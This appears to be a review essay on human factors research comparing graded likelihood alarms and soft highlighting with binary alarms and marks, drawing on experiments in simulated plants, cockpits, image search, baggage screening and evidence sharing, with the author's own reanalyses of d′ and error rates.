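Matching leads to unnecessary errors. Of the 52 warnings, about 15 were true, so someone who ignored them all would make about 15 errors. Someone who responded to 31% of them, with no way of telling which were true, would miss about ten faults and repair about twelve good containers, making about 22 errors. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to respond to every alert that is more likely true than false and ignore the rest.

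Researchers call such all-or-nothing behaviour *extreme responding*, and it becomes more common as an alert's predictive value moves away from the middle of the range. In one of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were true, compared with 90% when nine in ten were true. A graded system replaces one alarm of middling predictive value with several alerts, some of which are close to certain. This gives people more information and makes the best response to some alerts obvious.

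By the same rule, the binary group should have ignored every alarm, since 57% of the alarms were false and either error lost two points. Its 70% response rate was therefore too high under the experiment's scoring, though Wiczorek and Manzey describe it as insufficient and as a classic cry-wolf effect. Responding to every alarm would have been the right policy only if a missed fault had lost at least a third more points than a needless repair. In a real plant, a missed fault is surely at least that much worse.

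### Student pilots with three levels

Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a third alert level. In each of their two experiments, twelve student pilots kept a cursor inside a target box to simulate flying the aircraft. At the same time, they watched the traffic display, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The alerts were either coloured borders or a synthesised voice that said "conflict conflict" for the top level and "traffic traffic" for the middle one.

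In the first experiment, the pilots detected conflicts equally well with binary and graded alerts. Their tracking error was about 7% larger with graded alerts, mainly when the alerts were visual. They responded to conflicts faster with graded alerts when tracking was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. In the second experiment, which used a lower alarm threshold, graded alerts made conflict detection less accurate when tracking was hard, whereas Sorkin and colleagues had found a benefit from graded alerts under those conditions.

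Colcombe's dissertation describes these two experiments and two more, in which the pilots did mental arithmetic instead of tracking. The pilots took longer to respond with graded alerts in both of the added experiments. They detected conflicts more accurately with graded alerts in only one of them, and only when the alerts were spoken. In the last experiment, they took 11.8 seconds to respond to a middle-level alert and 7.3 seconds to a top-level one. The pilots did no better on their other task with graded alerts in any of the four experiments, so they gained nothing there to make up for a delay like that.

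Wiczorek and Manzey object that this wasn't a likelihood alarm, because the levels stood for different distances between aircraft. The distinction can matter because a conflict may be likely but far off in time, or unlikely but imminent, as Bustamante (2007) explains in *Using Likelihood Alert Technology in Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information*. Bustamante therefore proposed showing likelihood by colour and time by how fast the symbol for the other aircraft flashes.

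The objection isn't decisive, because the levels did differ in predictive value. In the first experiment, 81% of the top-level alerts were true, compared with 48% of the middle-level ones. But 57% of the passing aircraft were on a conflict course anyway, so pilots could learn almost nothing from an amber border about whether there would be a conflict, only that the case was hard to judge. In the chemical plant, by contrast, people could usually ignore a warning safely.

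The graded aid may also have been slightly worse than the binary one. If half of the middle-level alerts count as alarms, its d′ in the first experiment was 1.15, against 1.33 for the binary aid. Wickens and Colcombe elsewhere give the graded aid a d′ of about 1.55, but that doesn't fit their own table of events. If the graded aid was slightly worse, that could have hidden a small benefit from grading the alerts. In the second experiment, however, they put both aids at about 1.5, and graded alerts again brought no general benefit.

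A more likely explanation is that the pilots had to look at the traffic whatever the alert level. To respond to a conflict, they had to find the other aircraft on the display and click on it with the left or right button to choose which way it should turn. They would have had to look even if the red alert had been completely reliable. In the chemical plant, by contrast, people could respond to a red light by clicking "repair" without checking anything. Colcombe similarly suggests that graded alerts might bring major benefits where operators cannot inspect the raw data.

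### More levels or a better threshold?

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested whether three levels of alert are better than two. They used the same simulated plant, with 44 students and no option to check. One group had the binary alarm, and another had the three-level system from the earlier experiment, which consisted of a green light and two levels of alert. The third group had a four-level system, which split the 52 warnings into 18 amber ones, half of them true, and 34 yellow ones, of which 18% were true. After a practice session, the experimenters told all the students how often each kind of alert was correct.

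The students responded to 38 of the 68 binary alarms. With three levels, they responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With four levels, they responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones. They made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four. Grading therefore had a benefit in this experiment, though a limited one. The students made fewer needless repairs with the graded systems, but the number of missed faults didn't differ reliably between the groups.

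The number of correct orders didn't differ either, unlike in the earlier experiment. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the binary group responded to fewer alarms this time, so the graded system had less time to save. But the graded system still saved about ten clicks per 100 containers, compared with about 14 in the earlier experiment, and that drop seems too small to explain the different result. With around 15 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment is the only one described here in which grading clearly improved performance on the other task.

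Wiczorek and colleagues also noted that the extra levels might have helped only by leading students to adopt a stricter threshold. Students with the four-level system treated yellow warnings almost like green lights and responded to most amber ones, much as if they had a binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber. If this explains the results, a stricter binary alarm should work just as well.

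Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, built that alarm. It sounded only when the four-level system would have shown amber or red, and 69% of its alarms were true. They compared it with the three systems from the earlier experiment and analysed data from 59 people. With the strict binary alarm, people missed fewer faults and had a higher joint d′ than with any other system, although the alarm by itself missed more faults than the others. The four-level system gave a higher joint d′ than the ordinary binary alarm, but the three-level system did not do so reliably. The groups didn't differ in how many orders they completed.

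The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence about three- and four-level alarms, because the 2020 paper may well include the earlier participants and add a fourth group. Some details of the procedures differ, but the settings were the same, and the three groups common to both experiments total 44 people in each.

### Why the strict alarm won

The design of the plant task explains much of this result. Participants could not see the containers, so they had no evidence of their own to combine with the aid's. Their joint d′ could not rise much above the aid's 1.7, however many levels it reported. In the earlier calculations, the benefit of finer reports came from cases where the person and the aid disagreed, which could not happen here. Participants could use the extra levels only to choose which alerts to act on.

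The numbers of true and false alerts at each level show how much that choice affected errors. With the ordinary binary alarm, the best policy was to ignore it, which gives 30 errors per 100 containers. With three levels, the best policy was to respond only to red alarms, which gives 18 errors. A fourth level doesn't reduce that number. Exactly half of the amber warnings were true, so people would make the same number of errors whether they responded to them or not. Always following the strict binary alarm also gives about 18 errors.

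The right-hand column below shows how people's actual responses compare with these limits. It is calculated by applying the response rates that Wiczorek and colleagues observed to the true and false alerts at each level. They did not test the strict alarm, so its result is calculated as if people simply followed it.

| Alarm system | Errors per 100 containers with the best policy | Errors per 100 containers at actual response rates |
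|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 30 | 36 |
| Three levels | 18 | 23 |
| Four levels | 18 | 19 |
| Binary, strict threshold | 18 | 18 |

The assumption in the last row is safe because Zirk and colleagues report that everyone in the strict-alarm group had the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms. The fourth level seems to have helped by making the yellow warnings so unreliable that people ignored them instead of matching. People using the strict alarm had nothing to match.

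Zirk and colleagues suggest that many users of the four-level system had reduced it to two levels. Ten of the 14 ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and about half responded to nearly all the amber ones. Only people who did both were treating the system as a binary alarm, and from these figures there could be anywhere from three to seven of them.

Other experiments varied the threshold and the number of levels separately. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, had 100 students fly a simulated drone and decide when to release weapons. Accuracy was highest with graded alarms, particularly when the aid was prone to false alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey note that a graded alarm with a low first threshold was still no better than a binary alarm with a high one, which fits the result from the plant.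 Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) crossed the same two factors again and concluded that a graded aid prone to false alarms was better than the alternatives. So it isn't settled that a binary alarm with a high threshold always does as well as a graded one.

According to Zirk and colleagues, Shurtleff (1991) asked people to classify polygons as friend or foe with either a binary aid or one that had four, six or eight levels. People did better with four or eight levels than with two, but the graded aids didn't differ reliably from one another. None of these comparisons included a binary aid with a strict threshold, so the benefit could again have come from the threshold.

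### Why designers may still prefer a low threshold

The strict alarm leaves seven of every 30 faulty containers unmarked, compared with one for the low-threshold alarm. Engineers who follow a fail-safe approach will find that many misses hard to accept. Zirk and colleagues doubt that developers would build a strict alarm if they could be held responsible for the events it missed. They recommend a four-level alarm as a compromise, since it still marks every event that a low-threshold alarm would.

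The plant's scoring also worked against a low threshold, because it penalized a missed fault no more than a needless repair. If people always obeyed the alarms, the low-threshold one would lead to 28 more needless repairs than the strict one but six fewer missed faults. It would be the better choice if a missed fault were at least about five times as bad as a needless repair, a modest ratio for an aircraft or a reactor.

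But people didn't always act on the alarms. At the response rate in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, the low-threshold alarm leads to about 22 needless repairs and 14 missed faults. The strict alarm leads to 11 needless repairs and 7 missed faults, so it is better however serious a miss may be. The low threshold improves safety only if operators act on most of the alarms. Participants might have done so if they had lost ten or twenty points for each missed fault, but none of the plant experiments tested this.

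A graded system has an advantage that the experiments couldn't show. If a miss suddenly becomes more serious, for example because a backup pump is out of service, operators can start responding to yellow warnings too. They can't do this with a strict binary alarm, because the containers that would have set off a yellow warning look the same as all the others that passed.

Wickens and Colcombe's pilots even performed better with the lower threshold. In the second experiment, where the binary aid raised four false alarms for every miss, pilots had a d′ of 3.38 for detecting conflicts, compared with 1.89 in the first, where the aid made both errors equally often. Their tracking was also better. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and the two experiments used different pilots. Conditions were also more favourable than in the plant. Because conflicts were so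 common, about 70% of the alerts were true even with the lower threshold, and pilots could dismiss a false alert by looking at the traffic. In the plant, more than half of the low-threshold alarms were false, and participants had no way to find out which.

Strict thresholds are easier to justify where problems develop gradually. Zirk and colleagues give the example of hospital patient monitors, where a higher threshold may only delay an alarm until the patient's condition is clearer. They also suggest letting operators set the threshold themselves. In the few experiments that have allowed this, people tended to choose stricter thresholds than designers do.

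## Do graded marks help people find targets in images?

A radiologist reading a mammogram or a screener reading an X-ray has the raw evidence on the screen. An aid can draw a box around a suspicious spot, which shows where a target might be as well as whether there is one. A single image may get several boxes, and the person can check and dismiss each one without interrupting another task.

A box also changes how people search the rest of the image. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews several studies of this effect. In a 1993 study by Krupinski and colleagues, radiology residents looked briefly at chest X-rays with a circle around one region. They judged possible tumours better inside the circle but found fewer of the tumours outside it. The circle didn't indicate whether a tumour was present, so attention alone must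 explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues (2001) gave radiologists marks from aids of varying quality. An aid that marked 90% of the targets, with one false mark for every two images, improved their performance. Poorer aids made it worse, mostly because the radiologists overlooked unmarked targets. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that readers missed twice as many targets when the aid marked the wrong place as when it marked nothing.

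Marks affect untrained readers in the same way. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which correct marks helped people find cancers in mammograms, but misses rose sharply when the mark was wrong or absent. Kunar attributes this to people coming to depend on the marks instead of their own search.

In the 2022 experiments, people saw 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which showed a cancer. The aid boxed the cancer in 60 of those 100, boxed the wrong place in 20 and drew nothing in the other 20. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 normal mammograms, so about one box in five marked a cancer. People missed fewer cancers overall when the boxes appeared after they had searched the image themselves, and they raised no more false alarms. When the boxes were optional, people asked for them on 34% of trials.

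Those boxes were all binary. Marks that were bolder where the aid rated a target more likely might draw people to the wrong place less easily. In 2002, St. John and Manes tested a search aid whose marks showed how likely a target was in a particular location. According to Swanson's 2010 master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, the graded marks helped only when they were reliable, and they complicated people's path through the image.

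In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga argue that grading lets people deal with strong signals at once and leave weak ones for later. The inventors of likelihood alarms made much the same case. The argument is about the order in which people deal with signals, so it applies particularly well to search, where a person has to look at one place before another.

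### Rings around patches of dots

When Kneusel and Mozer wrote their paper, they knew of only one other study that compared graded and binary marks in this way, *Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Information Can Be More Effective Than Binary Marks* by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016). Observers in that study saw six patches of coloured dots, at most one of which was a target. The dots in a target tended towards red and those in the other patches towards blue-green, with a d′ of 2.5 between the two. The simulated aid also had a d′ of 2.5, but it used a separate signal that the observers couldn't see, so its errors were independent of theirs.

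The binary aid drew a grey ring around any patch above its threshold, which 90% of targets and 10% of the other patches exceeded. The graded aid, which the paper calls *analog*, drew a turquoise ring around all six patches, with a more saturated colour where the evidence for a target was stronger. Observers clicked on the most target-like patch and then rated how likely it was to be a target on a six-point scale.

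The measure of accuracy was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a display with a target gets a higher rating than one without. Fifteen people took part in the first experiment, and one was excluded for answering "target" almost every time. AUC was higher with graded rings than with binary ones (p = .017), and people took no longer to answer. They also did better with the graded rings and coloured dots together than with the rings alone, so they weren't simply copying the aid.

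A second experiment, with 12 people, varied the binary aid's threshold and how often a target appeared. The lenient aid marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches, and the stricter one marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches. AUC was higher with graded rings than with the lenient binary aid, but the advantage over the stricter one was not statistically reliable (p = .10). The results were similar whether half of the displays contained a target or a tenth did.

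Judging from the test statistics, the average advantage of graded over binary rings was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual differences in both experiments. If those differences followed a bell curve, about three people in four did better with graded rings. But the gain for each person was small, and Cunningham and colleagues call the effects modest. Theory also predicts a small gain. For a single patch, a person and an aid that each have a d′ of 2.5 could together reach 3.54 with the full evidence value and about 3.26 with a binary report.

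Each display has six patches and at most one target, so the marks are less trustworthy than one would expect from the error rates. In 100 displays, half of them with a target, there are 50 targets and 550 other patches. The binary aid in the first experiment would ring 45 of the targets and 55 of the others, so most of its rings would be wrong. When two patches have a grey ring, the observer can use only the dots to choose between them. Graded rings would usually differ, which would help the observer choose.

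When half of the displays have a target, the same count gives a predictive value of 30% for the lenient aid and 59% for the stricter one. When a tenth do, the values are 7% and 21%. The paper's own figures are much higher because they allow for only one patch per display. Yet performance with the two binary aids did not differ reliably. In the chemical plant, people did much better with a strict alarm, but they had no other evidence. False marks did less harm in Cunningham's study because observers could look at a ringed patch and reject it.

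A third experiment tested whether grading has to cover the whole image. Fifteen people saw an asterisk beside each patch instead of a ring. In one condition, patches above the binary threshold had an asterisk graded in shades between black and blue, and the rest had a white one. People did better with these partly graded marks than with binary marks (p = .036). They did about one percentage point better still when every patch had a graded asterisk, but that difference could easily be due to chance. An image of a lung or breast doesn't have six set places to mark, so a designer may prefer to grade a few suspicious spots and leave the rest unmarked.

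### Soft highlights and hard boxes

Kneusel and Mozer changed the image itself instead of adding marks to it. In their first four experiments, people recruited online searched arrays of handwritten digits for the digit 2. In what they call *soft highlighting*, a simulated aid gave each digit a value between 0 and 1, and digits with higher values appeared darker. With *hard highlighting*, every digit above 0.5 was dark and the rest were equally pale.

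Soft highlights helped people look in the right places. In an experiment with 37 people and one target per array, each extra digit added 29.6 milliseconds to the search without highlights, 20.6 with highlights from an aid whose d′ was about 1, and 16.2 with highlights from an aid whose d′ was about 2.6.

The direct comparison of soft and hard highlighting used three weak aids, with d′ values of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25. Forty-one people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 digits. They found more 2s with soft highlights than with hard ones (p = .003). After nine seconds, the standardised effects for the three aids were 0.22, 0.32 and 0.27, which are usually considered small.

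The likely reason is again that most hard marks were wrong. With the weakest aid, a cut at 0.5 darkens six or seven of the ten 2s and 32 of the 90 other digits, so only one dark digit in six is a target. Among digits with values above 0.9, one in three is a target. People who saw soft highlights could start with those digits and work down. A hard cut at 0.9 would pick out the same digits but leave eight or nine of the 2s pale, so no single threshold could have both marked most of the 2s and singled out the digits most likely to be targets.

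Digits are easy to recognise once a person looks at them, so these experiments mostly tested where people looked. In the last three experiments, people searched satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant, which was hard to recognise even when they looked straight at it. The aid was a real neural network that examined small patches of each photograph. With hard highlighting, a red box surrounded each place where the network's smoothed output was above 0.5, about six boxes per image. With soft highlighting, a red tint covered the image and was strongest where the output was highest.

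In the first satellite experiment, every image had a restaurant, and 84 people clicked until they found it, with a buzzer sounding after each wrong click. The second experiment, with 90 people, kept the buzzer, but a third of the images had no restaurant and people could give up. In the third experiment, also with 90 people, they could submit only one location and learned afterwards whether it was right.

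| | No highlights | Hard boxes | Soft highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks per image (first experiment) | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Restaurants found (second) | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Time spent on images without one (second) | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found with one answer (third) | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Average d′ (third) | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

In the first experiment, people who used both formats took 5.2 seconds to find the restaurant with soft highlights and 7.4 with hard boxes. A drawback appeared in the second experiment, where people spent almost two seconds longer on images without a restaurant. Nearly every image in routine screening has no target, so a similar delay would add up quickly.

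The third experiment is the best test of judgement, because people could no longer keep clicking on suspicious places until the buzzer stopped. The advantage of soft highlights over hard boxes shrank to 0.15 in d′ in this experiment, a standardised effect of 0.36 (p = .057). Kneusel and Mozer get p = .045 when they correct for extreme scores differently, but that doesn't make the result much firmer. Each person saw only eight images with a restaurant and four without in each condition, so individual scores were very noisy.

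Even so, people and the network worked well together. Pooling everyone's answers gives a d′ of 1.90 without highlights, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with soft highlights. The network alone had a d′ of 1.97 or 2.19, depending on its threshold. If unaided people and the network made independent judgements, weighting them optimally would give a d′ between 2.74 and 2.90, so soft highlights brought people close to that limit. The comparison is rough, since the d′ values assume that each image contains 100 possible restaurant locations. A highlight can also raise the person's own sensitivity by drawing attention to a place they would have skipped.

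In the second experiment, the network gave about a quarter of the restaurants a value below 0.5. People found more of these with soft highlights than with boxes or no help, presumably because a faint tint still drew their attention. But boxes did not measurably hurt people's ability to find unmarked restaurants in this experiment, so it can't show whether soft highlights avoid that side effect.

The soft highlights on the satellite images differed from the boxes in more than grading. They coloured whole areas, included places below the threshold and had no outlines. The experiment with digits matched the two formats more closely, and Cunningham and colleagues' partly graded asterisks isolated the effect of grading better still. Graded marks had a small advantage in both cases, which makes it less likely that the satellite results came from the look of the boxes.

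### How close are these marks to the evidence value?

A ring whose colour varies continuously with the aid's evidence is a visual form of direct evidence sharing. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 remark that nobody seemed to have tested such sharing is therefore true of numerical reports but a little too broad for visual search.

The turquoise rings fit the definition best, because their colour depended on the strength of the evidence and not on how common targets were. Kneusel and Mozer describe their simulated values as the aid's confidence or probability, but these behaved like evidence too. With the weakest aid, a 2 was three times as likely as another digit to get a value of 0.9. Since only one digit in ten was a 2, a digit with that value had a 25% chance of being a target, not 90%. Participants didn't need to work out this probability, because they could search from dark to light.

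That is also why we can learn little about a single case from the digit experiments. A screener looking at one bag with a score of 1.3 can't compare that score with 99 others on the same screen. Cunningham's task is closer to the screener's because observers had to decide whether their chosen patch was a target. They clearly used both the ring and the dots, but they too saw six rings side by side, which gave them a scale for judging each one.

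It is also unclear how finely people distinguish the colours. An observer may see a ring only as strong, middling or weak, in which case a continuous display works like a three-level one. None of these experiments compared continuous marks with three or four distinct shades. In the calculations for a single case, a few categories recovered most of what a binary report loses. The benefits found here could all have come from having more than two levels, so they don't show that people need the exact value.

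### A verdict without a location

In a thesis, Swanson tested graded reports that did not mark a location in the image. 115 students looked for abnormal cells in simulated medical samples. Each image showed five overlapping grey shapes for two seconds, and in half of the images one shape was more distorted than the rest. The aid's message appeared for a fifth of a second just before each image. A binary aid reported "NORMAL" or "ABNORMAL". Three graded aids could also give a neutral message, "Waiting for sample…", when the evidence was near the middle.

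All four aids had a d′ of 2. The graded ones differed in the width of the neutral band, so the aid with the widest band gave a verdict least often but was right most often when it did. A different group of 23 students used each aid, and a fifth group worked without an aid.

Students did better with an aid than without one. They did slightly better with the graded aids than with the binary one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15). The width of the neutral band made no reliable difference either.

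These aids could hardly have produced a large benefit. The right-hand columns below show the results of the earlier formulas for contingent criteria for a person who uses each report perfectly, at two assumed skill levels.

| Aid | Images with a verdict | Verdicts correct | Best joint accuracy, person's d′ = 1 | Best joint accuracy, person's d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
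| Narrow neutral band | 82% | 90% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| Medium neutral band | 64% | 94% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Wide neutral band | 47% | 96% | 81.9% | 90.1% |

The narrow band adds about one percentage point, but the wide one makes even an ideal user slightly worse off. In uncertain cases, a neutral message replaces the verdict, so the person no longer learns whether the aid's evidence favored yes or no. Messages of "weak yes" and "weak no" would have kept that information. On average, the three graded aids should have been slightly worse than the binary one for the less skilled person and half a percentage point better for the more skilled one.

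With groups of this size, the comparison was likely to detect an effect only if it was fairly large, around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against graded reports in general, but it illustrates that a third category can help very little if its boundaries are in the wrong place.

The students may have cared about this too. Swanson cites a 2009 baggage-screening experiment by McCarley, in which people were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one, but preferred a graded aid that gave its verdict more often. "Waiting for sample…" is also an odd way to say that the evidence is balanced, since it suggests that the aid has no evidence yet.

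### Graded alarms in baggage screening

The most recent of these experiments is also the least favourable to grading. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students at Tsinghua University search X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. They had nine seconds per image, and 30% of the images contained one of these items. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. A red rectangle marked any item the aid detected, and the grading appeared in the message below the image.

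Everyone used both alarms for 100 images each, but the aid was right 70% of the time for one group, 80% for another and 90% for a third. Zhou told the students which aid they had. The table gives d′ for the aid alone and for people using the binary alarm, which can be calculated from the gains Zhou reports. The last column shows how often the likelihood alarm gave one of its two uncertain messages.

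| Aid's reliability | Aid alone | Person with binary alarm | Uncertain messages per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 64 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 16 |

With the graded alarm (called a likelihood alarm), average sensitivity rose between the 70% and 80% groups, then fell to 1.87 in the 90% group, which had the best aid. With the graded alarm, people in that group did worse than the aid would have done alone. They did significantly better with the binary alarm than with the graded one (p = .003).

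Zhou suggests that fine distinctions are of little use when the aid is nearly always right, and that the extra messages cause stress and confusion. The first claim makes sense, because a better aid leaves fewer uncertain cases for grading to help with. But that should only remove the benefit of grading, not make it worse than a binary alarm, because anyone could recover the binary alarm exactly by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe".

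Confusion over the uncertain messages can't explain the whole drop. If people erred equally often on safe and dangerous bags, a d′ of 1.87 means about 17 errors per 100 images. By Zhou's figures, the clear messages were wrong only four times in 84. If people had followed all of those, they would have had to get 13 of the 16 uncertain images wrong to make 17 errors, which is much worse than guessing. So they must have overruled many clear messages too, although "Danger" and "Safe" were more accurate under the likelihood alarm than under the binary one. Perhaps seeing uncertain messages made people doubt the aid altogether, but the experiment doesn't show this.

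Each reliability group had only six people, and nobody was in more than one group. Six people were enough to detect a very large difference between formats within a group, but their habits are a poor guide to what other screeners would do. The apparent peak at 80% is especially uncertain because sensitivity with the likelihood alarm didn't differ reliably between the three groups (p = .23).

The exclusions add to the doubt. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions, that of a student who was less accurate than the aid. The study's most striking result is that students did worse than the aid, so excluding people for this could affect the comparison that matters.

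Zhou concludes that a likelihood alarm is preferable when the aid is less accurate. Students in the 70% group said in interviews that they wanted more information, even if it took them longer, but their performance doesn't support the recommendation, because the two alarms didn't differ reliably at 70% or 80%. The study still gives some reason to think that a finer report might do harm when the aid is very good, but that result needs repeating with far more people.

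### When grading seems to help

No experiment has varied all the relevant conditions together, so what follows is an inference from studies that differ in many ways.

Grading seems most useful when an image has many places where a target could be and most binary marks would be wrong. People can then use the strength of the marks to decide where to look first, as they did with the patches, digits and satellite photographs. In Swanson's and Zhou's experiments, the grading applied to a message about the whole image, so it did not help people choose between places.

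The number of uncertain cases probably matters more than the aid's accuracy. Zhou's best aid rarely marked a case as uncertain, and its graded alarm brought no gain. The satellite classifier was also very accurate on individual patches, but each photograph had so many patches that people still had to sort through several false boxes, and soft highlights helped.

The extra levels also have to add detail to the verdict instead of replacing it. Swanson's neutral message removed the verdict, but rings and tints added detail to it at every place they marked. Cunningham's asterisks did too, even when they graded only the places that a binary aid would have marked.

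Colour may have been easier to use than words, since people can compare two shades without deciding what either means. But the experiments with colour also graded individual places and had each person try several formats, which makes small differences easier to detect. Separating these explanations would require showing the same people the same evidence about the same places in two shades, in four shades and in a continuous range.

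## Has anyone tested giving operators the evidence value itself?

Bartlett and McCarley wrote in 2017 that direct evidence sharing was apparently untested, and in the same paper they gave people a number instead of a shade of colour.

The researchers' simulated aid drew an evidence value for each case, positive for orange and negative for blue. Its message gave the sign as a word and the size as a number, so "Orange 2.14" stood for +2.14 and "Blue 0.30" would have stood for −0.30. Participants therefore received the aid's whole evidence value, apart from some rounding of decimals. The researchers call this message a graded judgment, which suggests it belongs with the four-level and five-level aids of earlier studies, although it has no levels.

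Participants who saw the evidence value always received the aid's verdict too. The experiments therefore test whether the value helps people who already have a verdict, and a participant could read the verdict, such as "Orange", and skip the rest.

### Sorting orange from blue

Participants imagined that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into an orange strain and a blue one. Each sample was a square of 65,536 dots. In the orange strain, each dot had a 52% chance of being orange and was otherwise blue. In the blue strain, the odds were reversed. A computer that counted the dots would practically never make a mistake, but the difference is hard for people to see.

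The instructions described the aid as a chemical test, so it had its own source of information. Its values averaged 1.5 for orange samples and −1.5 for blue ones, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a d′ of 3. Its errors were independent of the participants' errors, as the formula for optimal weighting assumes. The instructions told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that a higher number meant it was more likely to be right, but did not explain what counted as high.

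The aid's message appeared for one second, followed by the image, which stayed on screen until the participant answered. Participants then learned whether they were right. Each person practised on 50 images without the aid and 50 with it, then judged 100 images each way.

The 40 people in Experiment 1 saw the verdict and the number, while the 37 in Experiment 2 saw only the verdict. The 36 in Experiment 3 also saw the number, and they gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Bartlett and McCarley excluded five people who could barely tell the colours apart, which left 36 in each experiment.

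| | Experiment 1: verdict and number | Experiment 2: verdict only | Experiment 3: verdict, number and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, alone | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Hit rate, with the aid | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate, alone | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| False-alarm rate, with the aid | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Gain in d′ from the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.20 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.83 |

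The aid helped in all three experiments. People were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. But the aid alone was right 93% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Showing the number made no visible difference, and the gain in Experiment 1 was even slightly smaller than in Experiment 2.

### Coin flips and probability matching

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with several ways of combining two judgements. The least efficient was the *coin flip*, which Bahrami and colleagues had proposed in 2010 for pairs of people. Under this rule, the shared answer stands if the person and the aid agree, and a coin toss decides if they disagree.

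The earlier worked example fits these participants well, since the person in it is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%. In every 1,000 cases, the two disagree on 204, and tossing a coin to settle those would give 102 errors. Both are wrong in another 11 cases, which makes 113 errors, compared with 67 from always copying the aid.

Probability matching, which people also showed in response to alarms, here means following the aid in 93% of cases, because it is right that often, and using one's own judgement in the other 7%. In the example, this leads to 73 errors, slightly more than copying the aid would, because the person overrules it at random.

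The table below compares these benchmarks with the pooled results of all three experiments. A negative shortfall means participants did better than the benchmark.

| Way of combining the judgements | Joint d′ in the worked example | Participants' average shortfall in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Best use of a binary report | 3.27 | 0.69 |
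| Answer "orange" if either does | 3.09 | 0.46 |
| Copy the better source | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | −0.27 |

Probability matching's predictions came closest to participants' sensitivity. They did not differ reliably from it in any single experiment, though the difference was borderline in the pooled data. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers who know the sensitivity of both the people and the aid could use probability matching to predict roughly how well people will do with the aid.

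But participants weren't matching. Someone who followed the aid in a random 93% of cases would contradict it only once or twice in 100 images. Judging from the criteria that Bartlett and McCarley estimated, their participants contradicted it about ten times. They lowered their criterion to −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and raised it to 0.60 after "blue". The best criteria for people with their eyesight were −1.19 and 1.19, so they moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They overruled the aid too often, but someone who uses a criterion overrules it mainly when their own impression is strong. Those overrulings harm accuracy less than random ones would, so the two strategies end up with similar accuracy.

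Bartlett and McCarley also fitted four models to people's individual answers. They scored each model with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of three to seven points counts as considerable evidence. The contingent-criterion model scored 2375, practically the same as the 2374 for a model in which each person defers to the aid with some fixed probability when they disagree. A model in which people copy the better source scored 2652, and one in which they answer "orange" if either source does scored 4120.

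The fixed-probability model fitted this well only on the odd assumption that participants' rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from almost never to almost always. Under the contingent-criterion model, people consistently moved their criterion too little, as they do in other detection tasks when signals become more common or errors have worse consequences. Bartlett and McCarley therefore prefer the contingent-criterion model. They propose testing the two models by varying how clear the images are, because only someone who uses a criterion would overrule the aid more often when sure of their own judgement.

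### How much benefit can the experiments rule out?

If everyone had used the aid perfectly, the full evidence value would have raised d′ by about 0.31 over the verdict alone (the difference between the pooled shortfalls of 1.00 and 0.69). That gain amounts to only one or two extra correct answers in a block of 100 images.

With the number, the aid's benefit in Experiment 1 was 0.07 lower than in Experiment 2. The 95% interval for the number's effect runs from −0.41 to 0.27. The full ideal benefit of 0.31 is just outside that interval, but half of that benefit is well inside it. Including Experiment 3, on the assumption that the points made no difference, narrows the interval to roughly −0.30 to 0.26, which still includes a benefit of 0.15.

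The comparison also involves different people in separate experiments, although the groups did equally well without the aid.

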